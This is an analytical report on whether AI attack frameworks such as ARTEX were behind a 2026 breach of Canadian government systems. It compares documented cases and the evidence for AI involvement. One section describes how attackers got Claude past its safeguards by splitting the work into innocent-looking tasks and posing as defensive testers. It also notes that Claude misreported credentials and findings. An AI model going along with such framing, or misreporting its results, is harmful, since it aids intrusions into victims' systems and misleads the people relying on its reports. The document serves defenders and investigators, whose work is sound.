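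Canadian officials could have very good evidence of AI use or hardly any, depending on which model the attacker chose. A company that runs a commercial service may have records of the attacker's requests, but no company has such records if the attacker ran a downloadable model on a private machine.

Less is documented about CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI than about ARTEX. The November advisory cautions that the tools "vary in capability and maturity", so findings about ARTEX may not apply to the other two.

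### How such a tool works

A language model produces text, so using one to attack a website requires other software that can act on its output. AI attack tools usually combine a model with ordinary security programs, such as scanners, and a running record of earlier attempts and their results. A controlling program passes information between these parts.

In the example of the invented town's campsite website, the attacker types in a goal, which is to get the booking records. The controlling program sends the model that goal, a list of the available security programs and the record, which is still empty. The model proposes a scan. The controlling program runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The result shows that the town uses an old version of the booking software, so the model proposes checking it for a known flaw. If the check fails because the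 login page has moved, the error message also goes into the record, and the model can use it when proposing the next step.

Without the record, the model might propose the same scan repeatedly, because it normally has no memory of earlier requests. If police seized the server before anyone wiped it, they might also be able to use the record to follow the attack step by step.

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence*, an undated guide to the most advanced models, AI can learn from errors and test results, then quickly adjust an attack and retry it. But the AI may be using the same scanners that testers have used for years, so a single request may look the same whether a model, a script or a person triggered it.

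### What AI speeds up at each stage

The Cyber Centre reports in the October bulletin that ARTEX helped Storm-0940 identify targets. The later advisory explains that attackers can use such tools to choose systems because they are exposed and vulnerable, which puts organisations of every size at risk.

ARTEX tested passwords and other ways into systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says attackers usually get in through weakly protected accounts, exposed systems and unpatched software, all of which they exploited long before they had AI. Models can also help find new openings by checking a program's code for mistakes. In a statement of 24 June, the Cyber Centre (2026) said that attackers were already using AI to combine several weaknesses into one attack and to write more convincing phishing messages.

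The November advisory contains the boldest claim about speed, which is that reconnaissance and exploitation (the first two stages here) once took days or weeks and "can now take minutes". The Cyber Centre appears to have taken this from its own ransomware guidance. The claim describes what is possible and doesn't indicate how long a typical attack takes.

**Exploring the network and gaining wider access.** The figure for these stages is firmer. In some of Storm-0940's attacks, less than three hours passed between selecting a target and gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. Privileged access means the powers of an administrator, who can usually read other people's files and create new accounts. The FBI and several news outlets also give the three-hour figure for ARTEX, but they may all be repeating the same finding, so their reports shouldn't count as separate measurements. The figure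 also covers only some of the attacks, perhaps the fastest ones.

At this point, an intruder has a lot of dull work to do, such as reading settings files and checking which accounts a stolen password opens. An agent can do this nonstop on many networks at once. Greig reports that ARTEX's agents have also mapped which organisations trust one another and broken into weakly defended suppliers.

**Taking data.** The bulletin describes what ARTEX did for Storm-0940 only up to gaining privileged access. The FBI also lists data exfiltration, or copying data out of the network, among the phases ARTEX can automate. CISA advises defenders to check outgoing traffic for anything unusual, because these tools may connect to outside services while stealing data.

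Attackers need AI least at this stage, since an ordinary script could have copied the NEXCOL documents once someone had access to them. A model could still help find the valuable files.

The Cyber Centre also writes that agentic AI can manage a single sequence of getting past defences, installing malicious software and erasing the evidence. If an attacker had done this in a federal network, investigators would have had fewer traces of what the AI did.

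According to CISA's alert, AI attack tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more ways into each one, but they do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

### What people still do

Both Cyber Centre documents state that cyber attacks are "not yet fully autonomous". People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do a growing share of the rest.

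People can choose the targets even if the tool also helps find them. A person might decide to go after defence ministries, for example, and leave the tool to work out which of their websites are exposed. "Oversee" could mean approving every command, or starting the tool in the evening and reading the results the next morning. The FBI's description of ARTEX, as Greig reports it, is closer to the second, with minimal human involvement after someone has set the initial objectives.

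This leaves open whether anyone set out to steal Canada's export files. The theft looks like the work of someone who wanted defence secrets, but an attacker could have told a tool simply to find weak government sites and only later discovered what NEXCOL held. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less security attention, including partner and supplier portals and "legacy services". NEXCOL, where outside companies file applications, fits that description fairly well. Human attackers also look for neglected portals, so this is weak evidence that ARTEX was involved.

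The Cyber Centre judges that AI is "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to malicious activity and warns that people with limited technical skill can use publicly available models. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex : 8 choses à savoir sur l'IA agentique qui accélère les cyberattaques* (2026) reports that AI fees came to as much as US$1,500 for some ARTEX campaigns. A criminal gang could easily pay that, so the use of such a tool would not in itself point to a foreign government.

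### The tracking figures

The Cyber Centre searched worldwide for servers and similar equipment connected to AI-enabled offensive security tools. ARTEX accounted for about 46% of what it found, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%. Several other tools made up the remaining 12% or so.

These are shares of the infrastructure the agency identified, and they could differ a good deal from shares of attacks. Attackers might use one server against hundreds of organisations, while another sits idle or belongs to a company testing its own defences. The figures also over-represent tools that are easy to recognise. If a government's hackers had built a private tool that nobody outside had studied, the count would probably miss it.

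Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on 5 November that Censys, a company that scans the internet to see what is connected to it, had detected 1,465 machines running exposed copies of ARTEX. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026), an article from the security company Suriq, reported that many were on rented hosting set up from templates. On 13 November, the FBI cited Censys for a figure of more than 1,600, which may simply reflect a later scan. The FBI thought the true total was probably much higher, since an outside scan misses copies behind firewalls or on private networks.

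The 12,000 copies of the code don't measure how widely people use it, because someone can copy code without running it, and security researchers would have wanted copies to study. But with that many copies, it is very unlikely that anyone can take ARTEX out of circulation, and the Cyber Centre tells organisations to expect it to stay.

The finding most relevant to Canada is in the November advisory, which reports, without giving a figure, threat activity against Canadian organisations from servers running ARTEX. The activity had been "ongoing for several months" and was continuing in several sectors. ARTEX came out in August, so the activity must have started fairly soon after its release. The Cyber Centre had not attributed it to anyone.

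The advisory also mentions Storm-0940 and calls China's state hackers the greatest continuing cyber-espionage threat to Canada. These references don't establish that China was behind the ARTEX servers, because the Cyber Centre describes the wider Chinese activity it has warned about before as "distinct" from the AI-enabled tool activity in the advisory.

### How to recognise a server running a known tool

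Many attack tools have a console, a web page from which the user controls them. If the console is open to the internet, a scanning company can visit it like any other website and record how it responds. Copies of the same program tend to respond in the same way, perhaps with the same page title or arrangement of files. Analysts call a distinctive set of such details a fingerprint. Another server that matches the fingerprint is probably running the same program.

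An organisation can then compare those servers' addresses with those in its own logs. A match means that a machine known to have ARTEX on it has contacted the organisation's systems. The Cyber Centre has not explained how it connected ARTEX servers with Canadian targets, but it may well have used a comparison like this.

The method can miss attackers who put the console behind a firewall, change the details that identify it, or send their traffic through other machines. It can also mislead analysts, because a rented server may have a new customer by the time they check it, and someone who has installed ARTEX on a server may attack from there with a different program.

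| What investigators find | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A server whose console matches ARTEX | Someone probably installed ARTEX there | Who did so, and whether for attack or testing |
| That server's address in an organisation's logs | The server contacted the organisation's systems | Whether ARTEX sent the requests, and whether anyone got in |
| A successful break-in from the same address | Someone used the server in an intrusion | How much of the work the AI did |
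| The tool's own records from the server | Which steps the agent took | Possibly who gave it the goal |

The Cyber Centre's public finding about Canada reaches the second row.

Defenders can also look for unusual behaviour, which the agency's guide to advanced models recommends over relying on known signatures. CISA suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. These signs may reveal an attack with a tool nobody has seen before. They are less useful for establishing that AI was involved, since people and ordinary scripts can leave them too.

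### Whether these servers were behind the federal breach

As of 5 December, officials had not publicly connected the ARTEX servers to the breach of NEXCOL or to the wider activity in federal networks. The November advisory predates the discovery of the NEXCOL breach. CISA's alert is dated 30 November, the day Canada disclosed its incident, but it mentions only cases in the United States.

The Cyber Centre warns that targeting of this kind "is not an indication of compromise", though it does show that Canadian systems are "within reach of these tools". LeBrun (2026), in *Canada’s Cybersecurity Agency Says It’s Tracking ‘Ongoing’ AI Agent Cyberattacks*, quotes this caveat in full, but readers who saw only his headline could have thought the agency was reporting successful attacks.

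If an AI-enabled tool was involved, ARTEX is still a reasonable first guess, though the evidence is circumstantial. It is the most common tool in the Cyber Centre's count, and servers running it were targeting Canadian organisations in the same months the government began to see unauthorized activity.

The 46% share does not mean there is a 46% chance that attackers used ARTEX on Canada, because whoever took the export files may not be typical of the people who run these servers. A well-funded spy agency could build its own tool, although Storm-0940's use of ARTEX shows that a state-linked group may be content with a public one. The Cyber Centre also does not say whether the servers targeted federal departments.

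The agency could probably test the link by comparing the addresses of known ARTEX servers with NEXCOL's logs from the time of the break-in, and it may already have done so. A match would strengthen the case considerably, but the lack of one would not rule ARTEX out, since the attackers could have used an unidentified server.

### Noisy for now

In the October bulletin, the Cyber Centre judged that much of this activity was "widespread and noisy enough to be detected by sophisticated cyber defenders". Noisy activity leaves traces that stand out. For example, an agent that tries a hundred ways into a system may leave a hundred entries in the system's logs, most of them failures. The FBI made a similar point about ARTEX, whose many attempts set off defenders' alarms.

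Greig reports that ARTEX works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up, and the intruder could have the data before anyone reads the alert. For this reason, the Cyber Centre advises organisations to decide in advance who can cut off an account, an application or a network. It warns that decisions that once left time for discussion may soon have to be made within minutes. The precautionary shutdowns in November fit that advice, whatever tool the attackers used.

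The word "sophisticated" also matters because the Cyber Centre protects federal networks with its own sensors and analysts, while the town with the campsite website may have one part-time technician who never looks at the logs. The agency can only describe activity that it or its partners have noticed, so the evidence behind its assessment would leave out any attackers who already use AI without being noticed.

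Amazon executives say attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their AI tools leave recognisable traces, according to *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026). For instance, an AI agent that logs in with an employee's stolen password may look like that employee.

The Cyber Centre thinks that, as AI improves, attacks that use it will probably be aimed at more specific victims and be harder for defenders to notice. It does not explain the forecast in detail, but a better model should need fewer failed attempts, and an attacker can instruct an agent to work slowly. Counts of exposed consoles and bursts of traffic would then be less reliable measures of AI-enabled activity, since they could fall just because attackers had learned to hide.

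## Cases where investigators documented what the AI did

Investigators have described the AI's work in other attacks in far more detail than Canadian officials have described it in the attacks on their networks. Microsoft studied attacks on users of its cloud services, and the American security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of attackers' AI agents. A year earlier Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reviewed its own customers' records. Each company saw a different part of an attack, and none saw all of it.

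### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, is about Storm-0940, a group the company describes as aligned with the Chinese state. From September, the group used ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Most of the attacks failed. The best-known successful attack went through ConnectWise, an American company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' systems.

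ConnectWise sold a service that backs up email and files from Microsoft 365. Customers give such a service standing permission to read their data without anyone signing in. The attackers had stolen the service's credentials, the keys it uses to prove its identity, so they could pose as the service to one customer after another. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches many victims through a supplier they share.

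The campaign had two parts. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that in the four days to 14 October Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed. The next day it turned to ConnectWise, and it later tried the stolen credentials on more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

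The most quoted figure from the case, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, appears to be the peak rate of the failed password guessing. Microsoft put it in the same sentence as the 2,250 customers, and *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) ties it to the ConnectWise breach in its headline, so a reader could easily take it for the speed at which AI agents broke into companies. The group can't have kept up that rate for long, since 151,000 attempts would then take less than an hour.

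The reported number of victims also grew. Burke writes that Microsoft counted attempts on 2,250 customers and did not disclose how many succeeded. Huntress, another security company, saw sign-ins at more than 1,000 customers, and over 300 of these appeared to succeed. Its analyst Jonathan Semon cautioned that some of those customers did not have the backup application, so a successful sign-in did not always give access. But the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) refers to a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, which is probably an overstatement.

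### Which stages the agents handled

Microsoft researchers quoted by Kapko say that ARTEX sped up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of the stolen application credentials. In some customers' systems, the agents then explored the directory of users and groups, added their own credentials so that the attackers could return, and made changes involving privileged roles.

That covers every stage of an intrusion except taking data. Microsoft described ARTEX as able to carry out an intrusion through to data theft, but this was a description of the tool's capabilities. The company said of the ConnectWise customers that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean anyone had accessed or stolen data.

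AI probably made the most difference after the sign-in. A short script can try the same stolen credentials on 2,250 systems. But every company arranges its users and permissions differently, so a person or a model has to read what each system returns and work out which account is worth changing.

The figure of under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access almost certainly comes from Microsoft alone. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports it as Microsoft's finding "in multiple instances". The FBI's alert includes the figure under the same footnote number as its account of the ConnectWise attack.

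Much less is on record about what people did. Microsoft's researchers wrote that the agents acted "on behalf of the threat actor" and that ARTEX needs little human involvement. In the passages that Greig, Kapko and Burke quote, the researchers do not say who chose ConnectWise, who stole the credentials, or whether a person approved the changes to privileged roles, steps that mattered more than most of the 151,000 password guesses.

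### What Microsoft's evidence was

Microsoft runs the sign-in system that Storm-0940 was attacking, so it could count the attempts and see what changed in customers' accounts afterwards. It linked the ConnectWise attack to the group because, Greig reports, internet addresses that ConnectWise had made public matched ones from Microsoft's own investigations. The match is evidence of who was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the group used AI.

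Greig, Kapko and Burke do not explain how Microsoft recognised the tool as ARTEX, but findings from a second company, the cloud security firm Wiz, give some support to Microsoft's account. Wiz tracked an attacker using ARTEX against IT and software firms in October and found that the activity overlapped with Storm-0940's, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). Wiz may have relied on Microsoft for the link to the group, but it was investigating other victims.

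Storm-0940 was not the only group to use AI in its attacks. On 25 November, the day Canada's foreign ministry learned of the NEXCOL breach, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX to speed up their "existing workflows" in reconnaissance, attacks on credentials and the exploitation of web applications. That wording suggests that experienced attackers were doing familiar work faster. Six days later, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin described intrusions into Linux servers that attackers had sped up with a different AI-assisted framework, apparently CyberStrikeAI, in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026).

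### The Vapor Panda transcripts

CrowdStrike had a piece of luck that Canadian investigators may not have had. Attackers were running ARTEX from a server that was sometimes open to the internet, and it exposed their tools, their target files and transcripts of what the agents had done. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the operation to a China-based group that the company calls Vapor Panda. (Security companies name groups separately, so Microsoft may know it by another name.)

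Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecommunications providers. At nine of them, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

The transcripts show that planning agents chose the next steps and worker agents carried them out, using DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator supervised and gave orders, such as to collect administrators' passwords or check which computers had security software.

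In one intrusion, the operator gave an agent authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. The agent used them to read mailboxes. It found settings for the victim's remote-access system in someone's sent mail and used those settings, together with a key from an apparent leak in 2024, to try to get further in.

In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) describes the operator as "mostly steering, not typing" and says the agents changed course when something blocked them. CrowdStrike concluded that agents let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, and that the group had not given up its usual mission.

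The planning agents in a single intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of words), equivalent to roughly a billion words of English. The total counts some text many times, because tools like this send much of the same record back to the model at every step. It measures the agents' activity and doesn't show how much they achieved.

This account comes from CrowdStrike alone, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither the company's report nor the news story based on it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The transcripts may be incomplete because the server was open only some of the time. They are still the strongest public evidence of what AI agents did during a real intrusion, because they record individual steps and some of the orders that led to them.

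### Anthropic's 2025 case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. In a report that November, it blamed a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty organisations and broke into only a few, according to *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*, an entry in the security company SOCRadar's campaign catalogue.

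The attackers connected Claude to ordinary security tools. They got around its safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack.

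A percentage like that depends a lot on what is counted. An agent can send thousands of requests to a server, so it soon accounts for nearly all the actions, and a person's choice of which organisation to rob barely changes the figure. The four to six human decisions are more informative because they are the points where the agent still had to wait for someone.

Anthropic could read both the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies, which is about as direct as evidence of AI use gets. It also found that Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered.

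Several security researchers, including the British specialist Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders can look for in their own logs. SOCRadar's entry on the campaign lists no domains under "indicators of compromise". Without such details or the names of the victims, outsiders could not verify the company's account. Critics also noted that a story about how much hacking Claude could do was a kind of advertisement for it.

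Anthropic originally wrote in its announcement that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is a much lower rate. The correction gave sceptics some encouragement.

In the ARTEX cases, CrowdStrike worked from the attackers' own files and found that agents did most of the steps while a person gave direction. Anthropic described a similar arrangement, so the finding makes its general account easier to believe, but it does not confirm Anthropic's percentages or its account of particular victims. The criticism of Anthropic for publishing so little still applies.

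The table compares these cases with what Canada has released.

| Case | Main evidence | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Sign-in and account records from Microsoft's cloud services | Scanning, password guessing, use of stolen credentials, changes to accounts and roles | Little on record |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Transcripts and files from the attackers' server | Planned and carried out steps from getting in to gaining wider access | Supplied some stolen keys, gave orders, supervised |
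| Claude misuse, 2025 | Anthropic's records of the attackers' accounts | 80 to 90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign |
| Canada, November 2026 | None published | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### What an AI company's records can show

If an attacker uses a commercial model through an account, the company that runs the model may hold a timestamped record of every instruction and reply. Investigators can use those records to see what the attacker asked for and which parts of the work the model did. The records may also be the only trace of AI use that never touches the victim's network. In an undated post on North Korean remote workers, Microsoft described attackers using models to draft phishing messages, summarise stolen data and debug malware. A victim who received one of those messages might be unable to tell that a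 model had written it.

The records contain less information about what happened on the victim's systems. An AI company sees those systems only through what the attacker's tools send back to the model, and the model may misreport it, as Claude did with credentials that didn't work. Investigators have to compare the conversation with the victim's logs before treating a claimed success as real.

An attacker can also divide the work among several models. Vapor Panda used two, so neither provider would necessarily have seen the whole operation. An attacker who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no records with a provider.

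### What attackers' files can show

Files from an attacker's server can be even better evidence, because they may cover every model and tool the attacker used. Investigators learned from attackers' own copies of ARTEX which models were popular with its users. Transcripts also let investigators separate what the agent decided from what its operator told it to do.

A copy of the program alone is much weaker evidence, since its owner may have broken in some other way. Investigators need the transcripts, or at least times and addresses from them that match the victim's logs.

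Investigators usually get such files only when an attacker makes a mistake or the police seize them, so the cases with the best evidence may not be typical. They over-represent attackers careless enough to leave a server open, and a more careful group might use its agents quite differently.

### Why speed is weak evidence

Server logs record times, so defenders nearly always have some evidence of an attack's speed, but speed can prove little about whether AI was used. At its peak, Storm-0940 made about 48 password guesses a second, which is too fast for a person typing but easy for a short script.

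The guessing looks more like the work of a script than of a thinking opponent. Greig quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98% of the activity produced lockout responses, which means the system had already blocked the account. Guessing at a locked account is a waste of time, yet 48 accounts received more than 1,000 failed guesses each. An agent may well have started the guessing and left an ordinary program to continue it, but nobody could tell from the log entries alone whether an agent or a person started the program.

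The time between different kinds of steps is more useful. Suppose the invented town with the campsite website finds that an intruder read a settings file, picked out the one password that mattered, and used it on the database server, all within twenty seconds. A person would need longer just to read the file. A script could do it only if its author knew in advance what the file would look like.

The three hours Storm-0940 took to gain privileged access is a loose measurement of this sort. A practised team with stolen credentials and a plan for a familiar cloud system might be as fast. It would find it harder to do this at many organisations at once, over a weekend, which is the advantage Microsoft emphasised.

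### What the pattern of activity adds

IntelFusions reports that, across the victims Wiz investigated, the agent consistently studied each application before attacking it, downloading the website's code, settings and technical documentation within minutes of first contact.

On the campsite website, an ordinary scanner would request the same few hundred pages it requests from every site. An agent might read the site's code, find a booking lookup that no page links to, and send its next request there. That request would make sense only to someone who had read the code. The guesses at the US Department of Education's website in June were similar, with several different values and then a basic attack within 40 seconds.

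People adapt too, and a skilled tester would have found the same booking lookup in an afternoon. The evidence for an AI agent is strongest when requests depend on earlier answers and arrive faster than a person could read those answers. Even then, a team with well-written scripts for that software could produce similar requests.

Investigators also can't tell from the speed and pattern of activity which model was used, what goal the attacker gave it, or how often a person intervened. If they had only the logs of a Canadian government server, they might be fairly confident that an agent was involved but still not know these details.

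### What incident responders saw

Companies in Canada were already calling for help with attacks of this kind before the government's announcement. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reported on 19 November that victims of AI-enabled attacks had kept Greg Davison on the phone all weekend. When he looked for help, the incident response firms he tried had no room for more work. (An incident response firm is one that a company calls in to stop an intrusion and find out what happened.)

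Hogg's report is good evidence that Canadian responders were busy and that people in the industry were blaming AI for it, but it is weaker evidence about any particular attack. Clients who called that weekend would have wanted the intruder out and their systems running again before anyone worked out whether an agent or a script had done the damage. Responders with other clients waiting may never investigate that question.

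Practitioners elsewhere have tended to talk about speed. Dustin Bolander, an American who runs companies that manage and secure other firms' systems, told Burke that hackers using AI were "moving 1,000 times faster". The figure was probably an impression rather than a measurement, and the description would fit a good script as well as an AI agent. Semon's caution at Huntress about what counted as a successful sign-in, by contrast, came from checking the records.

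## What other governments said about similar attacks

On 30 November, Canada's Office of the Chief Information Officer said that other organisations had detected "similar incidents", but gave no examples. News outlets named two, the attacks on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and on the European Commission. CircleID's *Canada Confirms Government Systems Breached in Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack* mentioned both alongside the Canadian breach and noted that nobody had established a link between the three. British and European Commission officials said more firmly than Canadian officials that AI was involved, but gave hardly any more detail about how it was used.

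### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) dates the cyberattack on the department to Thursday 26 November, the day after Canada's foreign ministry learned of the NEXCOL breach. According to *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the department took systems offline on the Friday, after someone tried to gain unauthorised access. Payments continued, but people could not make new claims online. The department said it had no evidence that customer data had been lost, although some of the affected systems hold personal data.

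Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack using AI tools, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden told the House of Commons that his department believed the attackers had used AI tools.

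Burnham gave a reason, which Canadian officials did not, but it is weak if it rests mainly on speed. He might have used "nature" to mean stronger evidence, such as requests that changed in response to earlier answers, but he did not explain. He was describing what defenders saw "when the attack became apparent", so his remark may not cover any earlier, less noticeable steps. Martin points out that Burnham did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself.

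The government has not said which agency judged that AI was involved. Bot Mutiny reports that experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British counterpart of Canada's Cyber Centre, are among those investigating.

An attacker may not have needed AI to cause this much trouble. In January the British government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet its target of securing every public body against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

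### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected the attack on it on 22 October and confirmed it internally on 26 October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of it only on 19 November, when the news outlet Politico first reported it and spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed it. He said publicising defensive measures could have made them less effective.

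The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which did not rule out a smaller breach. Four days later, the Commission warned users of EU Academy, its online learning site, about a data leak (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). The attackers had exposed names and email addresses, and the Commission suspended access to the site (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026). Phishers could use this information, but it is far less sensitive than Canada's export files.

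"Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," Regnier said, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). He also called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which could suggest that AI had planned the whole thing. He did not say which steps AI had performed, and he declined to name the tool or the attacker.

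He did say that the tool was publicly available, which he could hardly have known unless investigators had identified it or at least narrowed it down. An unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, had identified ARTEX. If so, the Commission has better evidence for its claim than the attack's speed, but CERT-EU has not published its method.

### What CISA, the NCSC and the FBI reported

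CISA's alert on AI attack tools is dated 30 November, the same day as Canada's announcement. CISA calls the tools "agentic offensive frameworks" and says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and organisations that run critical infrastructure.

A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had suffered such attacks (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The article also mentions recent cyber incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but CISA named no victims, so these were not necessarily AI-enabled attacks.

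In the alert, CISA tells organisations to rehearse for attacks on public-facing systems, stolen identities, exposed credentials and misuse of the permissions that let programs exchange data. Most of these are ways to get into a network or gain wider access to it, which suggests that those stages worry CISA most. CISA also wants responders to practise copying disks and memory quickly. Speed matters for establishing AI's role, because restarting a machine can erase whatever a tool left in its memory.

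In the alert, CISA defines the frameworks as using "super intelligence (SI) agents", a phrase that could mislead readers. Nothing else in the alert suggests that the agents have superhuman ability, and CISA writes that the frameworks do not change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target.

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. One of its three authors is an incident handler, so the post probably draws on actual cases. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) relays the NCSC's description of the attacks as automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

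*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an assessment that identified ARTEX as the predominant tool and named five others. According to the assessment, none of the weaknesses were new, and the security programs the agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. It said the agents add exhaustive searching at low cost, helped by illegally resold access to commercial models.

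The size of the "marked rise" is hard to judge because Martin gives no figure. Three weeks earlier, British officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements may refer to different things, or many of the incident reports may have arrived in November. ARTEX also became well known in October, so some organisations may have begun to recognise attacks they would previously have mistaken for ordinary scanning.

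On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors worldwide. On 1 December, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted the bureau's six-step programme for strengthening defences, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). Newsweek reported a further FBI warning on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

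*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

### Who names a tool, a stage or an attacker

| Source (2026) | Claim about AI | Basis given | Tool | Stage | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 30 November | "Appears" | None | Not named | Not named | Not named |
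| UK prime minister, 30 November | "Does indicate", then "confirming" | Speed and nature of the activity | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| European Commission, 19 November | "We can confirm" | None | "Publicly available"; ARTEX according to an unnamed official | Not named | Not named |
| NCSC, 24 November, on attacks in general | Rise observed | Incidents that organisations reported | ARTEX and five others | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, gaining footholds | Not named |
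| CISA, 30 November, on attacks in general | Use observed | Incidents it responded to | ARTEX and four others | "Stages", without saying which | Not named |

Governments that have just been attacked do not name tools. Agencies do name them when they write about many attacks at once, which they can do without revealing the evidence on a particular server.

Canada hedged its claim more than the other two governments did, but its evidence may not be the weakest. Burnham moved from "does indicate" to "confirming" without citing further evidence. Canadian officials may have had similar evidence and described it more carefully, or had better evidence and not disclosed it.

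### Whether the attacks share a cause

No official source links the three attacks to one campaign or one attacker. Canada used the word "similar", Britain has named no suspect, and Regnier would not say who was behind the attack on the Commission. His word "campaign" referred only to that attack. The Irish Times used the word "wave" in its headline, which is a fair description of the timing but could easily suggest a coordinated operation.

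All three victims are large public bodies that took online services down and blamed AI tools, but the targets are less alike. A spy would want Canada's export files, but would have less obvious use for the email addresses of people who took online courses. Benefits systems might attract a fraudster or someone who wanted to cause disruption. The attacks could be the work of three unrelated attackers, or of one attacker who ran a tool against every government website it could reach.

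Canada's foreign ministry and Britain's benefits department had problems within about a day of each other, but that is weak evidence of a link. The Canadian date is only the date of discovery. With attackers trying hundreds of organisations in a single campaign, two big governments could well find intruders in the same week by chance. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could also cause a cluster of attacks, because unrelated attackers would all hurry to exploit it before victims installed the patch.

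Even if the unnamed EU official is right about ARTEX, and whoever attacked the Canadian networks also used the tool, Canada still would not know who was responsible, because Storm-0940 is only one of several groups that have used it.

The resemblance to the British and European attacks makes it somewhat more likely that AI played a part in the Canadian ones. How much more likely depends on how Canadian analysts reached their view. If they found traces of an AI tool first and noticed the resemblance later, the foreign cases are useful support. If they suspected AI because the activity looked like what other governments were calling AI-enabled, Canada's judgment that AI "appears" to have played a part already relies on those cases, and they shouldn't be counted again.

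### Shared information and shared wording

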